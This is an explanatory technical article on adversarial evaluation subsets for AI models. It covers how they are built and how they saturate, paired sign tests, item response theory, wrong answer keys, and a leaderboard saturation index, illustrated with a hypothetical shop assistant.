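# Saturation of Adversarial Evaluation Subsets and When to Retire Them

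## What an adversarial subset is and how it stops being informative

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items, with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare artificial intelligence models. Some benchmarks contain an adversarial subset, made up of items that the makers selected or wrote because one or more models had failed them. The subset tests known weak points, and at first it separates better models from worse ones. It stops doing so once models improve, or their developers train them on those failures, and every new version passes nearly everything. The evaluator then has to find out whether the underlying weakness is gone, and decide whether to keep the subset, repair it, replace it or retire it (stop using it to compare current and future models).

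Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish a task from a benchmark. They define a task as a skill, such as answering multiple-choice questions about a passage. A benchmark represents that skill with specific texts, data and metrics, and they point out that there is no general way to prove that it does so faithfully. Most problems with adversarial subsets arise because the evaluator cares about the skill but observes only a pass rate.

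A slice is any part of a benchmark that evaluators score separately. *HiBug2* (2025), a paper on finding the slices where vision models err, notes that performance on a larger slice is more likely to carry over to unseen data of the same kind. The items in a slice usually share a feature that anyone could state in advance. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), for instance, defines slices by conditions on the data, such as all records of men from Germany. An adversarial subset is also a slice, but its items belong to it because a particular model, called the reference model, failed on them. A different reference model would yield a different subset from the same pool of candidates.

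### Three ways to make one

The easiest way to build an adversarial subset is to filter a pool of existing items. *SABRE* (2026), a method for testing models that answer questions about images, runs every candidate item through one model and keeps only those it answers wrongly. A more elaborate filter is AFLite, an algorithm that Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. It uses the reference model to turn each item into a list of numbers, trains many weak classifiers on random portions of the training data, and discards the items that most of them get right, repeating this until a round removes few items. Designers can also keep an ordinary test set alongside the filtered one. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), a paper on testing models' moral judgement, scored every candidate item with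 two small models, put the items with the largest errors in a hard test set, and sampled the remaining items for a normal one.

A filter of this kind keeps bad items along with hard ones. The filtering model's answer may be marked wrong because the model failed, but also because the image came out badly, the question is ambiguous, or the reference answer is wrong. *SABRE* therefore requires a person to check every item the filter keeps.

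Instead of filtering, evaluators can ask people to write new items until a model fails, showing them its answer immediately after each attempt. *Dynabench* (2021), a platform built for this, collects items in rounds. Each round starts with the strongest current models, and other people can check the items those models got wrong. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes a longer cycle in which developers also train the model on the items collected so far, and writers then test the updated model.

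*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of expert-written academic questions, combines writing and filtering. Several leading models tried each question before its author could submit it, and only questions the models failed went on to human reviewers. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, and the published set has 2,500.

The remaining source is deployed use. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises teams to turn failures that users report into test cases, and considers 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures a good start. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes one set built around cases that the company's existing models did not yet handle well, and another made up of conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. Failures from real use are more realistic than invented items, but they include only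 those that somebody noticed and reported. Anthropic also warns that user feedback is sparse and leans towards severe problems.

Evaluators choose items that models have failed, no matter how they obtain them, so the first scores will be low. OpenAI states that error rates on its difficult set do not represent those in average traffic. Phang and colleagues also worry that items aimed at one model may be unduly hard for models of that class without being hard in general.

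### One subset through four versions

Suppose a shop runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about returns. The shop's rules have exceptions, such as a limit of fourteen days instead of thirty for goods bought in a sale. The developers write 1,000 questions whose answers depend on an exception and ask the assistant each one once. The 200 questions it gets wrong become the adversarial subset, and this version of the assistant, version 1, becomes the reference model. The developers then test version 1 on the subset again, followed by three later versions.

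| Version | Pass rate | Items passed | Items failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the reference model, run again) | 20% | 40 | 160 |
| 2 | 70% | 140 | 60 |
| 3 | 96% | 192 | 8 |
| 4 | 99% | 198 | 2 |

Version 1 can score 20% on a second run of the subset, even though it failed every item the first time, because language models answer with some randomness. It would also fail about 40 of the 800 questions outside the subset, all of which it passed the first time, so its score on the whole pool would stay near 80%. This is regression to the mean, where results selected for being extreme tend to move back toward the average when the test is repeated. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026), a re-analysis of an existing benchmark, warns of the same effect in scores selected for being high. Phan and colleagues attribute models' above-zero scores on questions chosen to defeat them to the same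 randomness, and they caution that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

The 20% is useful mainly as a baseline for later versions to beat. It doesn't measure how often customers get wrong answers, because version 1 answers about four in five questions in the pool correctly, and the pool contains only questions about exceptions. It also doesn't allow a fair comparison with a rival's model, because a rival that scored 50% might simply make its mistakes on other questions. Bowman and Dahl object to adversarial filtering because a model can score higher by making different errors from the reference model, since the items that would expose those errors never entered the set.

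At 70% the subset is at its most useful. Version 2 passes 100 more items than version 1 did, and 60 failures remain for the developers to read and sort. Perhaps most of them involve two exceptions at once. Esposito and Zhang (2026) write in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that an item separates models best when its difficulty is close to what they can do, and that items far too easy or far too hard don't separate them. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), which concerns changes between versions of commercial models, applies the same reasoning to single items. An item that every model always passes, or always fails, gives no information about what changed from one model to another.

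At 96%, only eight failures are left, so a later version can gain at most eight items. As Anthropic's guide explains, only the hardest tasks remain near the top, so a large improvement in the model raises the score only slightly. Faulty items also make up a larger share of the failures. Suppose two of the original 1,000 questions had a wrong answer key. Version 1 answered both correctly, but the grader marked the answers wrong, so the filter kept the questions. They now make up two of the 200 items in the subset and two of its eight remaining failures.

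Version 4 fails only the two items that have wrong answers in the key. Its 99% is therefore the ceiling, the highest score a faultless model could get, so the subset can't measure any improvement in version 5. A score of 100% would be a worse sign than 99%, because the model would have to give both of the key's wrong answers. It might do so by mistake, but it might also have seen the key. Versions 3 and 4 differ by six items, and a statistical test would be needed to judge whether that is more than luck.

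### Why the score may have risen

The most welcome explanation for the rise from 20% to 99% is that the weakness is gone, and the assistant now reads any shop's rules through to their exceptions.

It may instead have learned these items, or their format. A targeted fix is a change developers make to a model or its instructions in response to known failing examples. Here the developers might train the assistant on the 200 questions, or add a line about sale goods to its standing instructions. The way they built the subset also allows a shortcut. Version 1 erred mostly by overlooking a shorter time limit, so suppose the customer is too late in 180 of the 200 questions. An assistant that refused every return would then score 90%. Anthropic similarly warns against one-sided tests, since a team that checks only whether an agent searches the web when it should may end up with an agent that searches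 for almost everything.

Not every targeted fix is suspect. Repairing known failures is ordinary engineering, and *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) accepts that producing the right answer within a fixed format is a real competence when deployment also uses standardised prompts and formats. But a fix that works only for a shop's current rules will fail when the shop changes them.

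A third possibility is contamination, in which test items enter the training data unintentionally. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, also counts close variants of test items as contamination. A published benchmark spreads through copies and discussions on the web, and a private one can leak, for example if old test logs end up in the text that a developer collects for the next training run. Unlike a targeted fix, which its developers know about, contamination can go unnoticed by everyone involved.

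Finally, the grader may be lenient. Suppose an automatic grader passes any reply that mentions the fourteen-day limit. Version 4, which is more talkative than version 1, recites the whole rule but grants the refund anyway, and the grader passes it. Graders can also be too strict. Anthropic describes one that rejected "96.12" because the answer key read "96.124991…". If a team relaxes a grader like that between two versions, the score rises even though the model hasn't changed. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* lists better prompts and stronger tools as other changes in test conditions that can raise a score.

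All these routes lead to 198 passes out of 200, and an evaluator who has only the score cannot tell which one produced it. A sudden rise does not settle the question, since a good training method and a leaked answer key can both cause one. The explanations can also combine, as the assistant may have understood sale goods and memorised everything else. To tell them apart, evaluators have to read the answers, search the training data where they have access to it, or write fresh variants, which are new items that test the same weakness and played no part in the fix. For example, a fresh variant could ask about a library whose loan rules have an exception. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* similarly recommends checking before release whether the gains survive when developers reword the items or delete parts of them.

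### Saturation, stagnation and the job that may remain

An evaluation subset is saturated when the best models score near the ceiling and evaluators cannot reliably tell them apart. This definition follows *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which requires both conditions. Matching human performance is not a condition, because models that have all passed the human level may still differ measurably. If the best models are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling, this is called stagnation.

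Suppose the five strongest assistants on the market all score about 55% on the 200 return questions. They may share a limitation that a new way of building models will remove, in which case the subset will start to separate them again. The test may also be too noisy or too coarse to detect real differences between them. Or the 90 questions they all fail may be faulty. In agent evaluations, if a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, Anthropic considers the task more likely to be broken than too hard. If an audit found that all 90 questions had wrong answer keys, the true ceiling would be 55%, and the subset that seemed stagnant would be saturated.

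In practice, evaluators seldom know the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues substitute the highest score any model has achieved, and concede that saturation is often hard to tell apart from a plateau below the ceiling. The substitute adds to this difficulty, because models clustered at 55% are close to the best score so far even if the true ceiling is much higher. Akhtar and colleagues also stress that saturation is not bad in itself, since on a valid test it can mean that models have mastered the task.

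A saturated subset can no longer measure improvement, but it can still catch regressions, cases where a new version breaks something that used to work. A regression suite is a set of items that models already pass, so its pass rate should be near 100%. Anthropic describes tests that "graduate" from measuring improvement into such a suite once their pass rate is high, and some benchmark owners write down rules for when to make this kind of change. As *Beyond the Mean* (2026) observes, scores on items near the ceiling can only go down, which makes those items useful for detecting regressions. If version 5 of the shop's assistant passed 170 items, 28 fewer than version 4, the developers would have good reason to hold it back.

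The 200 items would still be a poor regression test on their own. They include none of the 800 questions that version 1 answered correctly, so a version 5 that had begun to refuse valid returns could pass nearly all of them. They also detect the loss of a skill only if passing requires that skill. An assistant that has memorised the answers can keep giving them after it has lost the ability to apply an exception, and a grader that accepts any mention of fourteen days will keep doing so.

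## How to test whether a subset still separates two versions

Version 3 of the shop's assistant failed eight of the 200 return questions, and version 4 failed two. Both versions answer with some randomness, so a gap of six questions might be luck. An evaluator has to know which questions each version failed, as well as how many, to judge that.

### Only the disagreements count

Because the two versions answered the same questions, each question has one of four outcomes: both versions pass, both fail, only the new version passes (a fix), or only the old version passes (a break). Only the fixes and breaks, together called the discordant items, favour one version over the other.

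Quinn McNemar introduced the standard test for such data in 1947. According to *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), a 1998 study by Dietterich found McNemar's test preferable to a test on the difference between two proportions. The exact form of the test is a sign test. If the versions are equally good, each discordant item is like a fair coin toss between a fix and a break. The p-value is the probability that such tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed fixes and breaks, in either direction. By convention, evaluators call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

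*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 items and two methods. Both methods are right on seven items and both are wrong on four. The new method alone is right on eight and the old method alone on one, so the new method's accuracy is (8 − 1)/20, or 35 percentage points, higher. The test uses only the nine items on which the methods disagree. If each method were equally likely to be the correct one on each of those items, a split of 8 to 1 or more uneven would occur with probability 2 × (1 + 9)/512 = 0.039, so the gain is significant despite the tiny sample. In an example from the 2018 guide, one model alone is right on 25 items and the other alone on 15. That lead of 10 items is larger than the lead of seven here, but it is weaker evidence, with an exact p-value of about 0.15.

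Pairing makes the comparison more sensitive. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, attributes this to controlling for item difficulty, since a hard question is equally hard for both models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, across 40 comparisons between models from a public leaderboard, an unpaired formula typically required about 2.15 times as many items as the paired one.

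### Why a version with five failures cannot lose

If each discordant item were independently as likely to be a fix as a break, all n would go the same way with probability 2 × 0.5ⁿ. With no breaks, five fixes are therefore not significant at the 5% level (p = 2/32 = 0.0625), but six are (p = 2/64 = 0.031).

A successor can fix only the items that the current version fails. If the current version fails five items, five fixes are too few for a significant improvement on one run of the subset, even if the successor passes every item. Each item the successor breaks raises the number of fixes needed.

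| Items the new version breaks | Fixes needed for p < 0.05 | p-value at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 |

The shop's version 3 failed eight questions, but two of them had wrong answer keys, and version 4 failed those too. Version 4 fixed the other six and broke none, which gives p = 0.031. It only just reached significance even though it fixed every failure it could. If it had also broken one question, the p-value would have been 0.125.

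Suppose a version fails four of the 200 questions. If its successor fixes all four and breaks nothing, the score rises from 98% to 100%, but the p-value is still 0.125, so the subset can no longer detect an improvement. It can still detect regressions if they are large enough. If the successor fails the same four questions, the test detects a regression when it also fails at least six of the other 196.

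| Chance of breaking each passed question | Breaks expected | Probability that the test detects the regression |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 20% |
| 3% | 6 | 54% |
| 4% | 8 | 80% |
| 5% | 10 | 93% |

The subset can catch a fairly large regression but will usually miss a small one. It is less sensitive when a change fixes some questions and breaks others. If the successor also fixed the four old failures, it would have to break 13 questions before the test detected a regression, and at a break rate of 5% that would happen less than one time in five. The developers should therefore read every break themselves. Even one wrongly refused refund that the old version handled correctly is worth investigating, whatever the p-value.

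The six-fix requirement depends on the type of test and the number of comparisons. An evaluator who decides in advance to look only for improvement can use a one-sided test, which requires five fixes (p = 0.031). Comparing four successive versions with the same baseline creates four chances of a false alarm. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by four, which raises the requirement from six fixes to eight.

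Using the exact test also matters more here than in ordinary use. Many evaluators use a chi-squared approximation, which squares the difference between fixes and breaks and divides by their sum. With four fixes and no breaks it gives p = 0.046, but the exact p-value is 0.125, the chance that four fair coin tosses all agree. The bootstrap, a common method that repeatedly draws items at random with replacement and recomputes the difference, has the same problem. A resample of 200 items misses all four discordant ones only about 2% of the time, so the bootstrap also finds the difference significant. Kotawala found these approximations accurate in simulations, but with 500 items and accuracies between 50% and 90%, far from the ceiling. The methods can disagree even on large tests. Kotawala reports a 0.46-point gap between two models on 10,042 items that is significant by the approximation (p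 = 0.049) but not by the exact test (p = 0.054).

A more serious problem is that test items, unlike tosses, may not be independent. People who find one weak spot tend to write many variants of the same question. If all six of the shop's fixes were rewordings of one question about sale shoes, a single change in the assistant's behaviour could have produced them all, and the evidence would be closer to one toss than to six. Kotawala shows how large this effect can be on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to separate the models ranked fourth and fifth. Allowing for the grouping by subject raises that number to 13,621, because the gap between the two models came from a few subjects.

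Kotawala also states that the test treats the items as a random sample from a larger population of prompts. For an adversarial subset, that population is the set of questions that the same writers and reference model would have produced if they had gone on longer, not customer traffic.

### What a clean run proves, and how many items a small difference needs

Suppose version 5 passes all 200 questions, with the two wrong keys corrected. Its true failure rate on such questions could still be above zero. If it failed a fraction p of them, it would pass n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 200 passes without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, meaning that a model with a higher failure rate would pass all 200 less than 5% of the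 time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 passes without a failure.

The bound assumes fresh, independent items, so it does not apply to a model whose developers trained it on those 200 questions. It also covers only the case of no failures. For a few failures, evaluators often use a Wilson interval, as *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) does. Four failures in 200 give an interval of 0.8% to 5.0%, so a version that scores 98% could easily have a true failure rate of 1% or 4%.

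Halving the failure rate matters to users, but near the ceiling it is hard to demonstrate. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of items is

N = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same item. The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the significance level and the power. With separate sets of items for each model, ρ is zero. Telling a 2% failure rate from a 1% one then takes about 2,300 items per model. Telling 20% from 10% takes about 200, although the failure rate halves in both cases. A subset of 200 items can therefore be large enough in its early life and much too small later, without any change to its contents.

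Testing both versions on the same items reduces the number of items needed, by an amount that depends on how much their failures overlap. In the most favourable case, where the new version fixes half of the old failures and breaks nothing, the formula gives about 780 items. The six-failure rule gives nearly the same number, since 780 items would produce 7.8 fixes on average, with about a 79% chance of at least six.

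Software can miscalculate the number of items needed without any warning. Kotawala worked an example with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, which requires 1,028 items. Some textbook formulas and programs give a number for independent groups, which users then multiply by 1 − ρ to allow for pairing. In three of the five tools Kotawala tried, this produced 515, about half the correct figure, because the tool's output accounted for the variation in only one model's results.

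Writing thousands of new items is expensive, so evaluators often run the existing ones several times. This helps when failures are intermittent. A question that the assistant gets wrong one time in ten has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* runs each item three times and reports both the items a model solves in all three runs and those it solves at least once. Requiring a question to pass all three runs also makes a saturated subset harder, which leaves room to measure improvement. If each of the 200 questions has a 98% chance of passing a run, about four will fail in a single run, but about 12 will fail at least one of three. With a successor that has a 99% chance on each question, that number would drop to about six.

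Repeated runs don't help separate the versions if the same four questions fail every time, though such failures are useful to know about because they may come from a missing skill or a wrong answer key. Also, 600 answers to 200 questions are not 600 independent items. A safe way to use the repeats is to count how many runs each version passes on each question, then apply the exact sign test to the questions where the counts differ. The smallest significant result is again six such questions, all in favour of the new version.

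### Measuring how much each item contributes

The tests so far compare two versions at a time. Item response theory, which educational testers developed to evaluate exam questions, uses the results of many models to estimate what each item contributes. In its two-parameter form, a model with ability θ passes an item with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. The scale has no natural unit, and analysts usually fix it so that abilities have a standard deviation of about one.

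An item's information at a given ability, a²P(1 − P), measures how precisely a model's result on that item estimates its ability. It is greatest at P = 0.5, where the outcome is most uncertain. The table shows the information for a = 1 when the model's ability exceeds the item's difficulty.

| Ability minus difficulty | Probability of passing | Information | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
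| 0 | 50.0% | 0.250 | 100% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 79% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 42% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 18% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 7% |

An item four units too easy carries about 7% of the information of a well-matched one. Information adds up across items, so 200 questions that a model passes 98% of the time measure its ability about as precisely as 14 questions of the right difficulty. Items with higher discrimination lose information faster as the gap grows. With a discrimination of a = 2, a four-unit gap leaves about 0.1% of the maximum, so a subset of highly discriminating items that works very well for one generation of models can be nearly useless for the next.

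Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, applied a version of this model with a third parameter, for the chance of guessing correctly, to 29 English-language test sets. They saved 18 models at five stages of training each, which gave 90 answers to every item. For each item they calculated the slope of its curve at the ability of the best model, which they call locally estimated headroom. A steep slope means a slightly better model would be noticeably more likely to answer correctly. SNLI and MNLI, which test whether one sentence follows from another, had little headroom left. Quoref, a reading test, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense, had much more. Difficulty was a poor guide to headroom, because sets with many hard items did not always separate strong models from weak ones.

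These rankings describe the models of 2021, and Vania and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis as models improve. To test how well headroom predicts saturation, they refitted their statistical model without the four strongest language models. The new scores correlated at 95.5% with the original ones, which suggests that evaluators could have predicted saturation slightly in advance. Vania and colleagues did not examine whether the items measured the intended skills.

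If every model passes an item, the data don't constrain the item's discrimination, and the estimate reflects whatever the analyst assumed beforehand. Only 4% of the items Vania and colleagues studied had unanimous results, but most items in a saturated subset may have them. Their study deliberately included weak and half-trained models, and a developer can do the same by running old versions on the subset. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) describes a simple way to use the results, which is to remove items whose curves are too flat to separate ability levels, refit the IRT model, and repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

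Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, used a similar model to find faulty items. They analysed the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with 11,873 development items, and allowed discrimination to be negative. Weaker models pass an item with negative discrimination more often than stronger ones, which shouldn't happen if the question is sound. The researchers read 60 items, ten from each of six groups, and found far more flawed items in the group with negative discrimination than in the groups with ordinary values. The answer key for one flawed item marked the question as unanswerable although the passage answered it. Their three annotators agreed only modestly on which items were faulty (0.344 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so negative discrimination is better used to choose items for human review than to delete them automatically.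 The method also requires every model's result on every item, which leaderboard organisers often don't publish but a developer testing its own versions already has.

Pass/fail statistics use only one bit from each answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether the rest of the answer is still useful. It calls an item saturated if the three strongest models of the previous half-year all solved it. The paper had a judge model compare pairs of correct solutions to these items and used its preferences to predict how well newer models would do on harder items. The prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed every new model had the average ability of the older ones. That baseline is easy to beat, yet in mathematics and science the method failed to improve on it in four of ten periods. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated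 the first models trained to reason at length. A developer could still learn something from version 5's passing answers, even though its score can no longer rise.

### Why an unchanged model seems to improve

Regression to the mean biases all of these comparisons if one of the two runs was used to select the items. This is also why version 1 passed 20% of the questions it had just failed. The effect can be larger. For example, a model might fail each of 900 prompts 5% of the time and each of 100 others, which touch a real weakness, 80% of the time. In one run it would fail, on average, 45 prompts from the first group and 80 from the second, and the developers would keep these 125 as their adversarial subset.

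They then rerun the model without changing anything. It passes 95% of the 45 and 20% of the 80, which is about 59 prompts, or 47% of the subset. Its score in the selecting run was zero by construction. The comparison will therefore show a rise from 0% to 47%, with 59 fixes and no breaks, and the sign test will give a tiny p-value even though the model did not improve.

The model also passed 875 prompts in the first run, and it fails about 59 of those in the second, so the fixes and breaks cancel out over the whole pool. Selecting only the failed prompts kept the fixes and dropped the breaks. The reverse happens when a developer builds a regression suite from prompts a model passed once, because an unchanged model will then appear to have regressed on nearly 7% of them.

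Developers can correct for this by rerunning the reference model on the selected items, with the same settings that later versions will have, and using the new score as the baseline. They should leave the run that selected the items out of all comparisons. If a new version passes 60% of the 125 prompts, the improvement to test is from 47% to 60%, and several runs of the reference model will give a more precise estimate of the 47%. Developers can also reduce the effect when they build the subset by keeping only prompts that the model fails twice in a row. They would then expect about 66 prompts, all but two of them from the real weakness, and the unchanged model would pass about 23% of them on the next run. However, they would lose 36 of the 100 prompts they wanted.

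A second run corrects for luck, but it doesn't make the subset fair to other models. Phang and colleagues filtered four test sets with 18 different reference models and scored every model on each filtered set. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest reference models, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives about 33%. In so narrow a range, a few items could change a model's rank, and the ranking depended on which reference model was used for filtering. Scores fell disproportionately for models built from the same pretrained base as the reference model. Filtering also tended to select items whose labels human annotators disagreed on.

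### Wrong answer keys lower the ceiling

Some of those disputed labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged items whose labels looked unlikely, and five people then judged each flagged item, or each item in a sample for the two largest sets. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers estimate an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten sets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. When experts also examined photographs that the algorithm had not flagged, the estimate for ImageNet rose to nearly 20%.

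If 3.3% of the keys are wrong, the ceiling is 96.7%. The ceiling can be much lower in an adversarial subset, because the filter keeps faulty items, as it did with the shop's two. Suppose 33 items in a pool of 1,000 have wrong keys, the reference model answers all 33 correctly, and the filter keeps 200 items in total. The faulty items are then 16.5% of the subset, and its ceiling is 83.5%.

The paired test is fairly robust to faulty items. If an item's key is wrong and both versions give the right answer, both are marked as failing and the test ignores the item. But faulty items inflate the failure count, so it overstates how much room remains for improvement. If a version has eight failures and three are due to wrong keys, a successor can fix only five, which is too few for a significant improvement under the rule of six. Developers should therefore read the failures and exclude those caused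 by faulty items before counting them.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, did this reading on samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. From 300 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they removed 26 and corrected one. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

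On most of the fifteen benchmarks, more than half of the models' failures came from faulty questions, but some failures were real. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model available in January 2025 answered every question correctly. Most models misread a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, and decided that the pen, rather than the coffee, got full of ink. Several models, when asked which of two events came second, named the first more than 85% of the time. A developer who had dismissed the remaining failures as label noise would have missed that pattern. Cleaning makes each remaining failure meaningful, but it doesn't add items, so a cleaned subset with three failures still can't show that the next version is better.

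Inspecting every failure takes time. For multiple-choice tests, Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, propose a quick way to choose which questions to inspect first. They replace the wrong options with city names, which should make the right answer obvious. If models still choose a city, the answer key may be wrong or the question damaged, and a person should look at it. They found some agreement between the flagged questions and expert corrections of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but stress that a flag can also mean the replacement itself confused the model.

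A score above the ceiling, such as 100% on the shop's uncorrected questions, means that a model has matched wrong keys. A model that knows the subject will rarely match them. One that guesses among four options has a one-in-four chance of matching each, and about a 2% chance of matching six or more out of ten. An evaluator who finds faulty items can therefore keep them as a separate slice, scored against the original wrong keys. A high score on that slice suggests that the model has seen the answers.

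A score above the ceiling that faulty questions seem to set can have other explanations. Vendrow and colleagues found that on GSM8K and three other benchmarks, leading models had fewer reported errors than there were faulty questions. Many of the faults were ambiguities, and a model can read an ambiguous question the same way as the person who wrote the key. Models can also learn the habits of the people who label data. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 image models on the ImageNet photographs whose labels they had corrected. NASNet ranked first against the original wrong labels but 29th against the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models pick up systematic labelling errors, and that developers may have chosen designs that did well on the flawed test.

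A score above the ceiling is a reason to search the training data and write fresh variants, but it doesn't prove contamination. Reviewing only the failures will not uncover the problem. Vendrow and colleagues point out that their search could miss a faulty question if every model's answer agreed with the key. A contaminated model would look best on those questions.

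## What leaderboard records and replayed results show

Public leaderboards usually list only one average score per model, so they don't support item-by-item tests. Researchers have still used these averages to estimate how many benchmarks no longer separate the best models. When they also have the models' full answers, they can replay past evaluations to check whether a saturated benchmark still provides useful information.

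### An index built from five scores

Akhtar and colleagues analysed 60 text benchmarks. They first selected benchmarks that had a usable leaderboard and appeared in at least five of 61 technical reports and model cards that large developers had released since 2022. They then added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. For each benchmark they recorded the five best scores and properties such as age, size and whether the test data were public.

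The index they calculate measures only one of the two conditions in their definition of saturation, that the best models are indistinguishable. It begins with the standard error of a score, which is the typical size of its random error. For a score s on n items they use

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n^0.5 )

The textbook formula divides by n instead of its square root. Benchmarks in the sample range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and dividing by n would give the largest ones such small errors that they would hardly ever count as saturated. With the square root, a test with 500 items counts as if it had about 22, and one with 10,000 counts as if it had 100.

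The next step divides the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, by the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

The index is S = exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues label a benchmark's saturation very high if S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below 0.01.

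The saturation result for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, depends heavily on whether the problems count as 500 or as the square root of 500, about 22. On the leaderboard used for this analysis, OpenAI's o3 led with 99.2% (496 problems solved) and the fifth model had 98.2% (491). If the problems count as 22, the one-point gap has a standard error of 3.4 points, so R, the gap divided by its standard error, is 0.30 and S is 0.92, which is very high. If all 500 count, the standard error is 0.7 points, R is 1.40 and S is 0.14, which is low.

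The label changes between the two cases, but the conclusion about the models does not. Akhtar and colleagues treat the top models as statistically alike when R is at most 1.96, and both values meet that condition. The exact paired test also finds no significant difference at the 5% level. The leader failed four problems and the fifth model nine. Even if the fifth model also failed the four problems the leader failed, leaving five discordant problems in the leader's favour, p = 0.0625. At R = 1.96 the index is about 0.02, so most of the "low" range consists of benchmarks whose top models do not differ significantly by the paper's own test.

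The next table compares both settings for the five benchmarks that the paper presents as case studies: MATH-500; LiveBench, a regularly updated general test; LiveCodeBench, a programming test; TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions; and Humanity's Last Exam. The paper gives the square-root values, and the last column applies the same formulas with all items counted.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | S with the square root of n | S with the full n |
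|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.77 (high) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.70 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.40 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.001 (very low) |

All five change category, but their order stays the same. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, the 60 benchmarks also rank in much the same order under the two settings (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 (18.3%) keep their category. Using the top three models instead of the top five leaves 48.3% in the same category.

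Neither setting is clearly right. The square root is too cautious for Humanity's Last Exam, where the leader answered about 285 more questions correctly than the fifth model, yet R is only 1.23 and the two count as statistically alike. But items within a benchmark often depend on one another, as in the subject groups of MMLU-Pro, which is a good reason to count them as fewer independent items. The right discount depends on how the items cluster, which the square root doesn't take into account because it uses only the number of items.

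Using the full n causes a different problem. The first and fifth models are the extremes of a group, so their scores differ by chance even when the models are equally good. If five equally good models had independent random errors, the gap between first and fifth would average 1.64 standard errors, which gives S of about 0.07. A benchmark that could no longer distinguish between models would therefore typically be labeled "low saturation". The 1.96 threshold is also too lenient here, since five equally good models would exceed it about 29% of the time.

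The data can also contain mistakes. In an example table, Akhtar and colleagues list GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 564 items, but *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* gives the complete set as 198 questions. The square root of n in the formulas reduces the effect of this mistake. With the listed top scores, S is 0.80 for 564 items and 0.88 for 198, both high. If the formulas used n itself, the mistake would raise R from 1.35 to 2.28, and the top models would wrongly appear distinguishable.

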